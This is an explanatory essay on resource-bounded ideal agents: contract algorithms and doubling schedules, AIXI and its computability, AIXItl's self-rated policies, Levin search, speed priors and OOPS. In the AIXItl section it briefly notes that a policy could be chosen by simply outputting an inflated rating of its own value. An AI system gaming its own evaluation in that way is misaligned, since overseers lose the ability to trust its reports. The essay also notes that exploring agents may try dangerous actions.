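The universal program is an anytime algorithm. Dean and Boddy (1988) introduced the term in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. They considered a robot that classifies objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, so the robot has more time for some objects than others. To share its time among them, the robot needs anytime algorithms that a scheduler can also suspend and resume with almost no overhead.

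Many algorithms don't tolerate interruption. A *contract algorithm* must be given its running time in advance, and may have no answer if someone stops it early. Contract algorithms are often easier to design, and any of them can be made interruptible with the doubling schedule that Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein published in 1991. The schedule runs the algorithm for 1 second, then 2, then 4, and so on, and returns the last completed answer. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues explain in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (2002) that the longest completed run always lasts at least a quarter of the time elapsed.

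On a single processor, no schedule has a better worst case than doubling the run length each time. If each run is c times as long as the one before, the worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes, when the time spent is about c²/(c − 1) times the length of the last completed run. That ratio is 4 when c = 2, and 4.5 when c is either 1.5 or 3. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that no single-processor schedule can guarantee a ratio below 4, however irregular its run lengths.

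Bernstein and colleagues showed that the best possible factor for m processors, each running separate contracts, is (m + 1)<sup>(m+1)/m</sup>/m. This is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten, and it approaches 1 as m grows. The shorter wait takes more total computing, since ten processors working for 1.4 seconds use 14 seconds of processor time.

These limits assume that each run starts from scratch and that nobody knows anything about the deadline. Bernstein and colleagues pointed out that some algorithms can save results from one run to speed up the next. Iterative deepening in chess has the same form as the doubling schedule. The program searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and can use each search to decide which moves to examine first in the next.

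### Dividing the time

A robot with several objects on its belt also has to decide which one to think about. Dean and Boddy called this *deliberation scheduling* and gave an efficient method that works backwards from the last deadline. Suppose object A reaches the end of the belt in 4 seconds and object B in 10. The last 6 seconds are useful only for B, so the scheduler assigns them to B first. It then divides the first 4 seconds into small slices and gives each to whichever object's answer would improve faster. Most of them probably go to A, because B's answer is already good with the 6 seconds it has.

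The method depends on diminishing returns, which means each extra second spent on an object improves its answer by no more than the second before. Without this condition, choosing the fastest immediate improvement can fail badly. For example, a procedure that produces nothing for 7 seconds and then a perfect answer would never be given any time. Dean and Boddy also assumed that the robot's responses to different objects don't affect one another, that events come when predicted, and that switching between tasks takes no time. They ignored the scheduler's own running time because they considered it negligible when there are few events.

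A different problem arises when the parts of a system depend on each other. Suppose a mail sorter has one module that cleans up the image and another that reads the zip code from it, and both must succeed. The cleaning module succeeds 60% of the time if it gets 1 second and 90% if it gets 3. The reading module succeeds 50% of the time with 1 second and 80% with 3. If the successes are independent, the best use of 4 seconds is 1 for cleaning and 3 for reading, which gives a 48% chance of success (0.6 × 0.8). Spending 3 on cleaning and 1 on reading gives 45%. With 6 seconds, each module gets 3, and the chance rises to 72%.

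Once the designer has found the best split for each total, the pair has a performance profile of its own and can serve as a single module in a larger system. Russell and Subramanian cite a proof by Zilberstein and Russell that the time needed to find the best allocation grows only linearly with the number of modules. For the proof to apply, the modules must form a tree, in which each passes its output to only one other, and only a limited number can feed into any one module. If two modules use the output of a third, the third module's share of the time can't be chosen by looking at one branch alone.

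The best way to divide time between the modules depends on the total available. Cleaning should get 1 second out of 4 but 3 seconds out of 6, so the composite system is a contract algorithm even if its parts are interruptible. The doubling schedule makes the system interruptible, with the usual fourfold increase in running time. It makes sense to apply the schedule once, to the whole system, because using it inside the modules as well could make the increase sixteenfold.

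This is probably the approach's most useful result for a designer, who can first build a system that runs for a known amount of time and deal with the uncertain deadline afterwards. But the designer needs to know how each module's output depends on its running time and the quality of its input, and must choose the modules and their connections without help from the theory.

### How much can a constant hide?

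A fourfold cut in computing time can matter very little or a great deal, depending on how much time there was to begin with. On the accuracy curve that Russell and Subramanian assumed for the mail sorter, cutting a network's time from 20 seconds to 5 lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. Cutting it from 2 seconds to half a second lowers accuracy from 83% to 36%.

The factor is at least known in that case, but the definition of ABO allows any constant, including the 10<sup>50</sup> by which the exhaustive chess program was too slow. If perfect play scores at least as well as any program that fits on an ordinary machine, exhaustive search is average-case ABO for chess. ABO would then accept the program that bounded optimality was supposed to rule out. The worst-case definition helps even less. Because a chessboard never grows, n<sub>0</sub> can be set above the complexity of ordinary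 chess, and every program then qualifies.

Russell and Subramanian wrote that they would be happy with an ABO program for a nontrivial environment and machine "unless k were enormous", but they didn't say how large a k would count as enormous. The caveat is sensible, and it means that a proof of ABO is of little use to a designer until someone works out the constant. The universal construction's own factor is explicit, but it multiplies the constants of the component programs, and nobody knows how to build components with small constants for a task like chess.

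Russell and Subramanian also speculated, without proof, that ABO designs would stay much the same over a wide range of machines, provided the machine is neither so small that every change in speed matters nor so powerful that it can compute the ideal decision. This would answer the worry about faster chips. They hoped for a counterpart to complexity theory's "big-O" notation that would grade agent designs by utility, including suboptimal ones. Little work on ABO itself seems to have followed.

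Research on the doubling schedule has continued for much longer. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) extended the schedule to several problems at once, and *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) added a forecast of when the interruption will come. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) allowed for a probability distribution or several competing forecasts. In *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025), the forecast improves while the system runs, and the scheduler revises its plan after a completed run. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), only doubling schedules achieve the factor of four, under very mild assumptions. All of these papers take the contract algorithm as given and address only how long to run it.

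*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) uses a similar name for a different property. An agent has this property if its behaviour becomes optimal over time, either at every step or on average, in every environment of some class. The standard sets no limit on computation, and no computable agent can meet it for the class of all computable environments.

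## How can the ideal agent AIXI be given a time limit?

Russell and Subramanian started from a particular machine and looked for the best program it could run. Marcus Hutter instead began by defining AIXI, an agent that has unlimited computing power but knows nothing about its environment, and then asked how closely a real computer could approximate it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has defined the driver's problem exactly. He meant AIXI to provide a single definition that covers all such problems.

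### A prior over every computable environment

A universal machine U is a computer that can imitate any other computer when given the right program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. A million zeros have low complexity, since a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program for printing them is much shorter than the list itself. The first million digits of π look random but have low complexity, because a short program can print them and K doesn't depend on how long that program runs.

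In 1964, Ray Solomonoff used program length to define a probability for every string. Suppose U receives fair coin flips as its program. Any particular 10-bit program then comes up with probability 2<sup>−10</sup>, or about one in a thousand. The *universal prior* ξ(x) is the probability that the resulting output begins with x:

ξ(x) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>, over all programs p whose output begins with x

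Here ℓ(p) is the length of p, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. This prior predicts well, and *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) gives a bound on its error. If the data come from a computable probability distribution μ, the expected squared error, summed over an infinite sequence of predictions, is less than ln 2 × K(μ) plus a constant. Because this total is finite, the expected squared error must approach zero as the sequence continues. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 693 plus the constant.

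AIXI applies the same prior to an agent that acts. In each cycle k, the agent takes an action a<sub>k</sub> and receives a percept e<sub>k</sub>, which includes a numerical reward r<sub>k</sub>. The sum of the rewards plays the part of the designer's utility function. An environment is a program q that reads actions and prints percepts, so the prior becomes

ξ(e<sub>1</sub>…e<sub>m</sub> | a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub>) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, over all q that answer a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub> with e<sub>1</sub>…e<sub>m</sub>

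AIXI's action in cycle k is then

a<sub>k</sub> = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>) × ξ(e<sub>1</sub>…e<sub>m</sub> | a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub>)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the total weight of the environments that fit both the agent's history and one imagined future. The bracket is the reward in that future up to a horizon m, the last cycle the agent considers. Each Σ sums the results over the percepts that might come in one cycle, and each max picks the best action for the situation the agent would then be in. The argmax at the front returns the action for the present cycle. The agent takes it, receives a percept and repeats the calculation. The agent needs no separate learning step, because any program that contradicts the history drops out of the sum.

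Suppose that an agent can press one of two buttons and that only two programs still fit its history (in reality, infinitely many would). Under both programs, the left button gives a reward of 1. The right button gives no reward under the first program, which is 10 bits long, and a reward of 3 under the second, which is 12 bits long. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 1 for the left button and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI presses left.

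With three cycles left, pressing left every time is worth 3. Pressing right once and then staying with the better button is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4. AIXI therefore tries the right button first, although nobody has programmed it to explore.

### In what sense is AIXI optimal?

By construction, no policy has a higher expected reward under ξ than AIXI. Hutter expected a stronger result, that no other program could learn to solve problems in significantly fewer cycles. He described AIXI as "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", and he argued for this claim but did not prove it.

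One of his examples shows why a proof is hard to find. In one environment, pressing left in the first cycle leads to a reward of 1 forever, and pressing right leads to 0 forever. In a second environment, the rewards are swapped. No agent can do well in both, because it must choose before it has learned anything. A predictor doesn't have this problem, because a wrong prediction doesn't change the data that come next.

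Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every policy has this property. For any policy and any rival that does better somewhere, there is a computable environment that leads both to a point where they act differently, then gives the first policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 forever, so the rival does worse in at least one environment.

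AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but not of actions it never tries. Better guarantees exist for narrower classes of environment, such as bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Hutter showed that an agent built like AIXI, but with a prior that covers only bandit problems, eventually earns as much on average as an agent that knew the odds from the start.

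### How far AIXI is from being computable

No computer can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved this by contradiction for every universal machine. If AIXI were computable, another program could simulate it and act as an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else.

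This environment would be computable, so AIXI's prior would give it some positive weight w. The environment would have predicted every percept correctly, so its weight would never fall below w, and deviating from AIXI's policy would always be worth at least w. But AIXI would keep receiving zero reward, so its estimate of its own policy's value would eventually drop below w. AIXI should then deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it never does.

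Some uncomputable functions are still *limit computable*: a program can keep revising its answer and eventually get arbitrarily close to the right one. Such a program is an anytime algorithm, but there is no way to tell when its answer has become good enough. Functions that aren't limit computable require an imaginary device that can decide whether any given program halts. Leike and Hutter argued that an ideal agent that isn't at least limit computable would be useless as a guide to practical research.

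AIXI isn't limit computable by default, for two reasons. The first is that actions can tie. With two cycles left in the two-button example, pressing left twice and trying the right button first are both worth exactly 2. A program that computes the two values digit by digit can never confirm that they are equal, because the next digit might differ. Leike and Hutter avoided this problem by accepting any policy whose value is within a small ε of the best.

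The second reason is that some environment programs stop producing percepts. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent using the original definition chooses the second action. An agent using Leike and Hutter's "recursive" definition chooses the first, because that definition counts each reward as it comes. The recursive definition is also easier to compute.

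The table gives the levels within which they placed each version. Level 1 is computable, level 2 is limit computable, and anything higher may need the imaginary device.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| Infinite horizon, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| Infinite horizon, recursive definition | 3 | 2 |

The recursive version within ε of optimal meets their criterion, but there are other ways to interpret a program that stops. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) found no strong argument for the common view that the probability left missing when a program stops is the agent's chance of dying. They proposed treating it as ignorance about what comes next. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also points to reflective AIXI, a variant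 that treats the agent as part of its world and has a randomised anytime algorithm.

Limit computability gives a designer only a very weak guarantee, though. Hutter had already noted that AIXI's action could be approximated in the limit, but that convergence was too slow for direct use. There is also no performance profile, so a designer can't look up how good the answer will be after an hour.

### Why not put the limit on the prior?

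An obvious way to make AIXI computable is to exclude difficult environments. Hutter considered a prior that includes only environment programs that are at most l bits long and respond within a time limit t. There are about 2<sup>l</sup> such programs, so a computer can run them all and add up their weights.

Limiting the prior works reasonably well for prediction. In the simplest case, the program compares only two possible next symbols, so predicting takes about twice as much computation as calculating the probabilities. But an agent also has to plan, and AIXI's formula covers every sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon. Limiting the prior doesn't reduce the number of sequences. With two possible actions, two possible percepts and a horizon of 40 cycles, there are 4<sup>40</sup> sequences, about 10<sup>24</sup>, and the agent has to consider them for each of the 2<sup>l</sup>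 environments.

In chess, the resulting agent is guaranteed to beat only players that use brute-force minimax search in time t. Hutter concluded that the agent would be practically useless even if the factor of 2<sup>l</sup> didn't matter, because a brute-force player with a reasonable time limit "is a very poor player". Good chess programs ignore most continuations and reuse earlier results, but the time-limited prior does not account for either technique. The prior also excludes environments that are slow to compute, which might include a strong opponent or the chemistry of large molecules.

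### Policies that rate themselves

Hutter's solution was to search through programs that compute policies instead of searching through environments. A program can plan by any method, including the shortcuts a good chess program uses, if it is at most l bits long and takes at most time t per cycle. There are again about 2<sup>l</sup> candidates, and the agent should follow the best of them.

It is hard to tell which policy is best, because the natural measure, a policy's expected future reward under ξ, is as hard to compute as AIXI itself. Hutter therefore required each policy to output both an action and a rating of its own expected reward in every cycle. A policy could be selected simply by outputting an enormous rating, so he admitted only policies with a proof that their rating never exceeds their true expected reward, whatever the history. He called this property *valid approximation*.

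One kind of valid policy runs environment programs for a fixed time, adds up the weighted rewards found so far and uses the total as its rating. Rewards are never negative in this setting, so further computation cannot lower the total, and the rating never overstates the policy's value. Given enough time, such policies come arbitrarily close to AIXI's value.

The complete agent, called AIXI*tl*, works as follows:

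1. Generate every string of l<sub>P</sub> bits and check whether it is a proof, in some fixed logical system, that a policy is valid. Keep every policy that has such a proof.
2. Discard the policies that are longer than l bits.
3. Give each remaining policy a limit of t per cycle. If a policy overruns, stop it and set its rating for that cycle to zero.
4. Run all the remaining policies on the history so far, letting each one continue from its earlier work.
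5. Take the action recommended by the policy with the highest rating, receive the next percept and return to step 4.

Hutter's theorem compares AIXI*tl* with any policy that is at most l bits long, takes at most time t per cycle and has a proof of validity at most l<sub>P</sub> bits long. After every possible history, AIXI*tl*'s rating is at least as high as that policy's. Hutter calls this being "effectively more or equally intelligent". The costs are

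Setup time: O(l<sub>P</sub><sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>l<sub>P</sub></sup>)

Time per cycle: O(2<sup>l</sup> × t)

AIXI*tl*'s own code is short, with length O(log(l × t × l<sub>P</sub>)), because it finds the policies during setup rather than containing them.

Suppose that l is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, and t is one millisecond. There are 2<sup>100</sup> strings of that length, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. If all of them were valid policies, each action would take about 10<sup>27</sup> seconds, or roughly three billion times the age of the universe. If the agent had an hour for each action, l could be at most 21 bits. Presumably only a fraction of the strings are valid, but nobody knows how many.

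The setup takes even more computation. Hutter expected the proofs to be much longer than the policies, since a proof has to describe the policy it is about. With proofs of 1,000 bits, the formula gives about 10<sup>307</sup> steps. The agent runs the setup only once, but for any reasonable number of cycles it takes more steps than everything that follows.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem is about ratings, which aren't quite the same as rewards. Suppose policy A is worth 0.3 and can justify a rating of 0.3, while policy B is worth 0.9 but can justify a rating of only 0.1 in the time available. AIXI*tl* follows A, which has the higher rating. Hutter thought that, beyond a certain level of complexity, finding a good action always involves some kind of justification. But he conceded that a policy might be unable to turn this justification into a good rating within a reasonable time.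 A skilled driver, for example, can brake at the right moment without being able to derive a lower bound on the expected reward under ξ.

A policy may also be valid but have no proof of its validity that fits within l<sub>P</sub> bits, or no proof at all. AIXI*tl* never considers such a policy, however well it performs.

Another problem is that a policy's rating is based on that policy staying in control, but AIXI*tl* chooses again in every cycle. Suppose a policy would earn a reward of 10 if left in control, and rates itself at 10 in the first cycle. In the second cycle it runs out of time, so its rating is 0, which is still valid. AIXI*tl* then switches to a policy with a rating of 1 and may earn only 1 from then on. The theorem still holds because it is only about how the ratings compare within each cycle.

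Hutter discussed the related difficulty of carrying on someone else's plan. Taking over another player's chess game halfway through is usually hard, though replacing a weak player between games is easy. He expected fewer problems in environments that divide into loosely connected episodes.

Finally, AIXI*tl*'s guarantee covers only policies that use far less computing time than AIXI*tl* does. In the example above, these policies have a millisecond per cycle, while AIXI*tl* has 10<sup>27</sup> seconds. A policy that needs two milliseconds isn't covered, even though AIXI*tl* could run it in a negligible fraction of its own time.

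Bounded optimality doesn't allow this kind of comparison. On a machine with a millisecond per action, AIXI*tl* would produce null actions until long after the task was over, and would be scored accordingly. The guarantee is closer to asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows for faster hardware. But Russell and Subramanian's universal program needs a machine only four times faster than its rivals', whereas AIXI*tl* needs one about 2<sup>l</sup> times faster, even after its setup. Both theories ignore the human designer's effort, but AIXI*tl* runs through all its candidates again before every action, while the environment is paused.

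*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) distinguishes a system's "grasp", the performance it can reach across different computation budgets, from "grind", success that takes a lot of work. In these terms, AIXI*tl* is almost entirely grind. Levin search, an older method that also tries every short program, has the same factor of 2<sup>l</sup> in its running time.

Removing the limits on program length and running time doesn't make the agent faster. Katayama's *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes an agent whose environment models are written in a language in which every program halts, so it needs no time limit. It also needs no length limit, because it can calculate the value of each action to any precision even though there are infinitely many models. Small random changes to the prior make exact ties between actions vanishingly unlikely, so the agent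 can always eventually choose one.

Katayama's comparison with AIXI*tl* is imprecise. It treats l and t as limits on the models of the environment, as in the time-limited prior, but in AIXI*tl* they limit the policies. Katayama's result is about computability. The agent still plans by working through every sequence of actions and percepts, so for chess it would be no more practical than exhaustive minimax.

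### Has the problem only moved?

Hutter conceded that "we seem to have transferred the AI problem just to a different level." In 2000, he added that this was "in no way" a solution, but in 2003 he wrote only that it wasn't a practical one.

Hutter still considered the reduction worthwhile, because it turned the problem of AI into "(mere) computational questions". The other general-purpose systems he knew of either made stronger assumptions about their environment or were not clearly optimal. He also argued that a formal theory can be a great step towards solving a problem even when nobody can compute its answers. Researchers could derive practical methods by narrowing the prior, as statisticians had already done with Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

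Part of the defence is that separating learning from computing is useful. Hutter's example was an encrypted message together with the public key that encrypted it. Decrypting the message requires the prime factors of the key, and "find the factors, then decrypt" is a very short program. AIXI therefore needs hardly any experience to learn how to decrypt messages. Running the program is hard, but AIXI ignores the computation this takes. A theory that combined the experience and computation required into one measure would obscure that the agent already has all the information it needs, just as Savage's bettor does with the digit of π.

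This defence seems fair for problems like driving, which lacked a definition. It is much weaker for chess, where perfect play was already defined and the entire difficulty lay in the "mere" computation. A designer with a particular chip and task learns from AIXI what to aim for, but not which program to write. Hutter accepted that practical systems would need special-purpose algorithms from the start.

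AIXI still serves as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, places universal AI at the end of a continuum of machine intelligence and uses it as a formal basis for discussing what might lie beyond human-level systems.

### The choice of universal machine

AIXI's definition is incomplete because program lengths depend on the universal machine U, and nothing in the theory determines which U to use. Hutter listed this choice among the "unimportant details" in 2003, but it matters if AIXI is valuable mainly as a definition.

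He was right about prediction. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that the priors of any two universal machines agree to within constant factors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that, for predictable sequences, changing the machine therefore alters the total number of errors only by a constant. The data keep coming whatever the predictor does, and they eventually outweigh a poor prior.

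An agent may never collect the data that would correct it. Suppose the second program in the button example is 20 bits long on another machine instead of 12, and the first is still 10. The odds against the second program are then 1,024 to 1, so AIXI will try the right button only if it has more than 512 cycles left. With 500 cycles left, it presses left every time and never finds out whether it was wrong.

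Leike and Hutter constructed much worse cases. They took an ordinary universal prior ξ and an arbitrary computable policy, even one as simple as doing nothing. They then defined an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. Mixing this environment with ξ, in the ratio of 1 to ε, gives another legitimate universal prior, which they called the *dogmatic prior*.

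AIXI gets no evidence against the threat while it follows the policy, because the two parts of the mixture make the same predictions until it deviates. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε at 0.01, AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it. If the policy were to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the rest wrong, AIXI would score a third, which is less than the half it would score by tossing a coin.

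AIXI*tl* has no protection against a dogmatic prior. Its ratings are lower bounds on expected reward under that prior, so no valid policy that deviates could rate itself above ε. The proofs of validity prevent inflated ratings, but they don't correct the prior on which the ratings depend.

A second construction, the *indifference prior*, makes every policy equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime. The machine first reads a random string of bits and uses it to scramble each of the agent's actions, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward.

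These results also affect a measure of intelligence that Hutter developed with Shane Legg. It scores an agent by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same machine, but Leike and Hutter showed that it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the machines differ. For some machines, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a theory relative to the choice of machine.

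One reply is that nobody would choose such machines. The one behind the indifference prior is certainly odd, since it has no program shorter than the agent's entire lifetime. Leike and Hutter agreed that both constructions were unnatural and hoped they would help in the search for a natural machine. The search has been difficult. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution, based on how easily universal machines can simulate one another, that would give the more natural ones more weight, and found that none exists.

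Another proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate an agreed reference machine, and be imitated by it, using short translation programs. This leaves open which reference machine to choose, and it may not exclude the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter estimate that the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the original when ε is 0.01. The length of the translation program in the other direction depends mostly on the length of the descriptions of the original machine and the policy, and "do nothing" has a very short description.

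Another way to deal with a possibly bad prior is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore that Leike and Hutter discussed, adds periods of deliberate exploration. For any choice of universal machine, the gap between BayesExp's expected reward and the best possible expected reward, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp, so the extra exploration doesn't make the agent less computable.

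Exploration addresses the cause of the problem, which is that a bad prior keeps the agent from collecting evidence against that prior. But BayesExp has to try actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Its guarantee also compares the agent only with the best it can do from its current situation, so an agent that explores its way into an inescapable trap still meets the guarantee if it then does as well as it can inside the trap.

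## Can a search over all programs be made fast enough to use?

AIXI*tl* runs every short policy again before each action. In 1973, Leonid Levin had described a more efficient search over programs, for problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but checking proposed factors only requires multiplying them. Levin's method runs all programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time, and stops at the first answer that passes the check.

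The idea makes sense even with two programs. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Jürgen Schmidhuber considered a designer choosing between two ways of searching a tree of possible moves. Breadth-first search examines everything one move ahead, then everything two moves ahead, and so on, while depth-first search follows one line to its end before trying the next. Breadth-first search is often better, but it needs more memory and can become 10,000 times slower if its data spill onto disk. A designer who can't tell whether this will happen can run both at half speed, which never takes more than about twice as long as the better method alone.

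Levin search gives each program of l bits a share of 2<sup>−l</sup> of all the steps the machine executes. If no program is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most 1, because 2<sup>−l</sup> is also the probability that coin flips would produce that program. Suppose that running a program and checking its answer takes t steps. The program has received that many once the machine has executed T steps in total, where 2<sup>−l</sup> × T = t. The search therefore ends after at most

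T = 2<sup>l</sup> × t

steps, or sooner if another program finds an answer first. A computer that can run only one program at a time has to take turns, with time limits that double in each round. This costs at most another factor of four, as it did for contract algorithms.

Finding a 40-bit program, about five characters of text, that needs 1,000 steps to run would take 2<sup>40</sup> × 1,000, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, steps. At a billion steps per second, the search would take 13 days. For a 50-bit program it would take 36 years, and for a 60-bit program more than 36,000 years.

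The factor 2<sup>l</sup> doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so by the standards of complexity theory Levin search is as fast as the best algorithm for any problem of this kind. But a constant factor can still be too large for the search to be usable, and Schmidhuber quotes Levin making this point about 2<sup>500</sup>.

### Searching for proofs as well

Answers to many problems can't be checked quickly. For example, nobody can easily confirm that a chess move is the best one available. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) gave the example of multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers), for which he knew no check faster than the multiplication itself.

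Hutter's solution was to replace the check with a proof. The user supplies a slow program for the problem, or just a formal specification, and three processes run in parallel:

1. The first process gets 10% of the computing time and goes through all possible proofs in order of length. When it finds a proof that some program meets the specification within a certain time bound, it adds the program and the bound to a list.
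2. The second gets another 10%. It calculates the bounds for the input at hand, dividing its time among them as Levin search would, and keeps track of the lowest.
3. The third gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then 2, then 4, and so on, until a program finishes.

Let p be any program with a proof of correctness and a proven time bound t<sub>p</sub>(x) for input x. Hutter showed that his method takes at most

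5 × t<sub>p</sub>(x) + d<sub>p</sub> × (the time needed to calculate t<sub>p</sub>(x)) + c<sub>p</sub>

where d<sub>p</sub> and c<sub>p</sub> depend on the program but not on the input. The 5 comes from the third process. All its runs together take at most four times as many steps as the bound, and it has only 80% of the machine. The restriction to programs with proofs matters because, as Manuel Blum had shown, some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones.

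The standard way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about 2n<sup>3</sup> steps, and a cleverer one takes a multiple of n<sup>2.81</sup>. Suppose there is an undiscovered method that takes a multiple of n<sup>2</sup> log n, and that the necessary proofs about it exist. For large enough matrices, Hutter's algorithm would take only about five times as long as this method.

The exponential factor has moved into the constants. The first process needs on the order of 80 × 2<sup>L</sup> × L<sup>2</sup> steps to reach a proof of L bits, and this makes up c<sub>p</sub>. A 1,000-bit proof takes about 10<sup>309</sup> steps. Schmidhuber cites an estimate that a one-kilogram computer at the limits of physics could execute 10<sup>51</sup> operations per second, so even that machine would need 10<sup>258</sup> seconds. A matrix large enough to make this delay negligible would have more entries than the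 observable universe has atoms.

Hutter admitted his bounds on the constants were "tremendous". He pointed out that the n<sup>2.81</sup> method had a similar, smaller problem, since its constant was so large that nobody used it. Schmidhuber thought both Levin's and Hutter's searches could be viewed as academic exercises.

### A prior that penalises slow programs

The universal prior gives a program the same weight whether it takes a second or a trillion years. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed an alternative that gives slow programs less weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied it alongside a variant of their own:

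S(x) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup> / t(p, x), over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x, so a program is penalized as much for doubling its running time as for adding one bit to its length. Schmidhuber's prior is the same up to a constant factor, except that it has 2<sup>−2ℓ(p)</sup> in place of 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>, which doubles the penalty for length.

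Suppose two programs fit the data so far but predict different next symbols. One is 10 bits long and takes about a million steps (2<sup>20</sup>); the other is 25 bits long and takes 8 steps. The universal prior favours the short program by about 33,000 to 1. The variant favours the fast program by 4 to 1. Schmidhuber's prior still favours the short one, by about 8,000 to 1, because it penalises length more heavily.

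Both speed priors can be computed to any desired accuracy. The table shows how the computing time grows with n, the length of the data. Data are "easy" if some program can generate them in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Variant by Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute, any data | exponential | doubly exponential |
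| Time to compute, easy data | polynomial | exponential |
| Prediction errors, easy data | order of log n | order of log n |
| Extra errors, random source with easy probabilities | unknown | at most order of √(n log n) |

Filan and colleagues proved by contradiction that no program can compute either prior in polynomial time for all data. If such a program existed, another could use it to print, at each step, whichever symbol the prior made less likely. The resulting sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so a predictor based on the prior should make only about log n errors on its first n symbols, yet it would get every symbol wrong.

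So penalising slow programs makes the prior computable but not fast to compute, and the version with the better prediction guarantee takes longer. Filan and colleagues left practical applications to later work. Schmidhuber reported that searches which set their time limits at random, in the spirit of the speed prior, had beaten traditional methods on toy problems. But an agent would still have to plan, and neither prior reduces the number of action sequences it must consider.

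### Reusing earlier programs

Levin's and Hutter's searches start from nothing on each new problem. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) takes a series of problems and keeps every program that worked. It spends half its time on a new problem trying to extend the most recent successful program. The extensions need testing only on the new problem, because they already solve the earlier ones. It spends the other half trying new programs, which can call the stored ones or copy and edit them. A program can also redirect the search while it runs by changing the probabilities of the instructions that come after it.

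If the right program has probability P at the start of the search and takes t steps to create and test, OOPS finds it within about 8t/P steps. Splitting the time in half, doubling the time limits, and undoing failed programs' changes to memory each multiply the search time by at most two.

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on an ordinary personal computer, using a programming language of 73 instructions. The main test problem was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. OOPS could not solve the problem for more than three disks within a week.

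Schmidhuber then had OOPS start with 30 easier tasks, printing n ones followed by n twos for n from 1 to 30. OOPS solved the first five by adding more and more code to an untidy program. For the sixth, finding a new five-instruction program that called itself was quicker than extending the old one, and the new program solved all the rest. These 30 tasks took about 0.3 days. After roughly three days, OOPS also had a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, and it finished all 60 tasks in four days. The largest Hanoi task had 30 disks and required over a billion moves. AI planning programs of the time tended to fail above 15 disks.

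The Hanoi program began with three instructions that raised the probability of every instruction in the earlier solution. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster. Sunehag calls stored results of this kind "work-reducing information".

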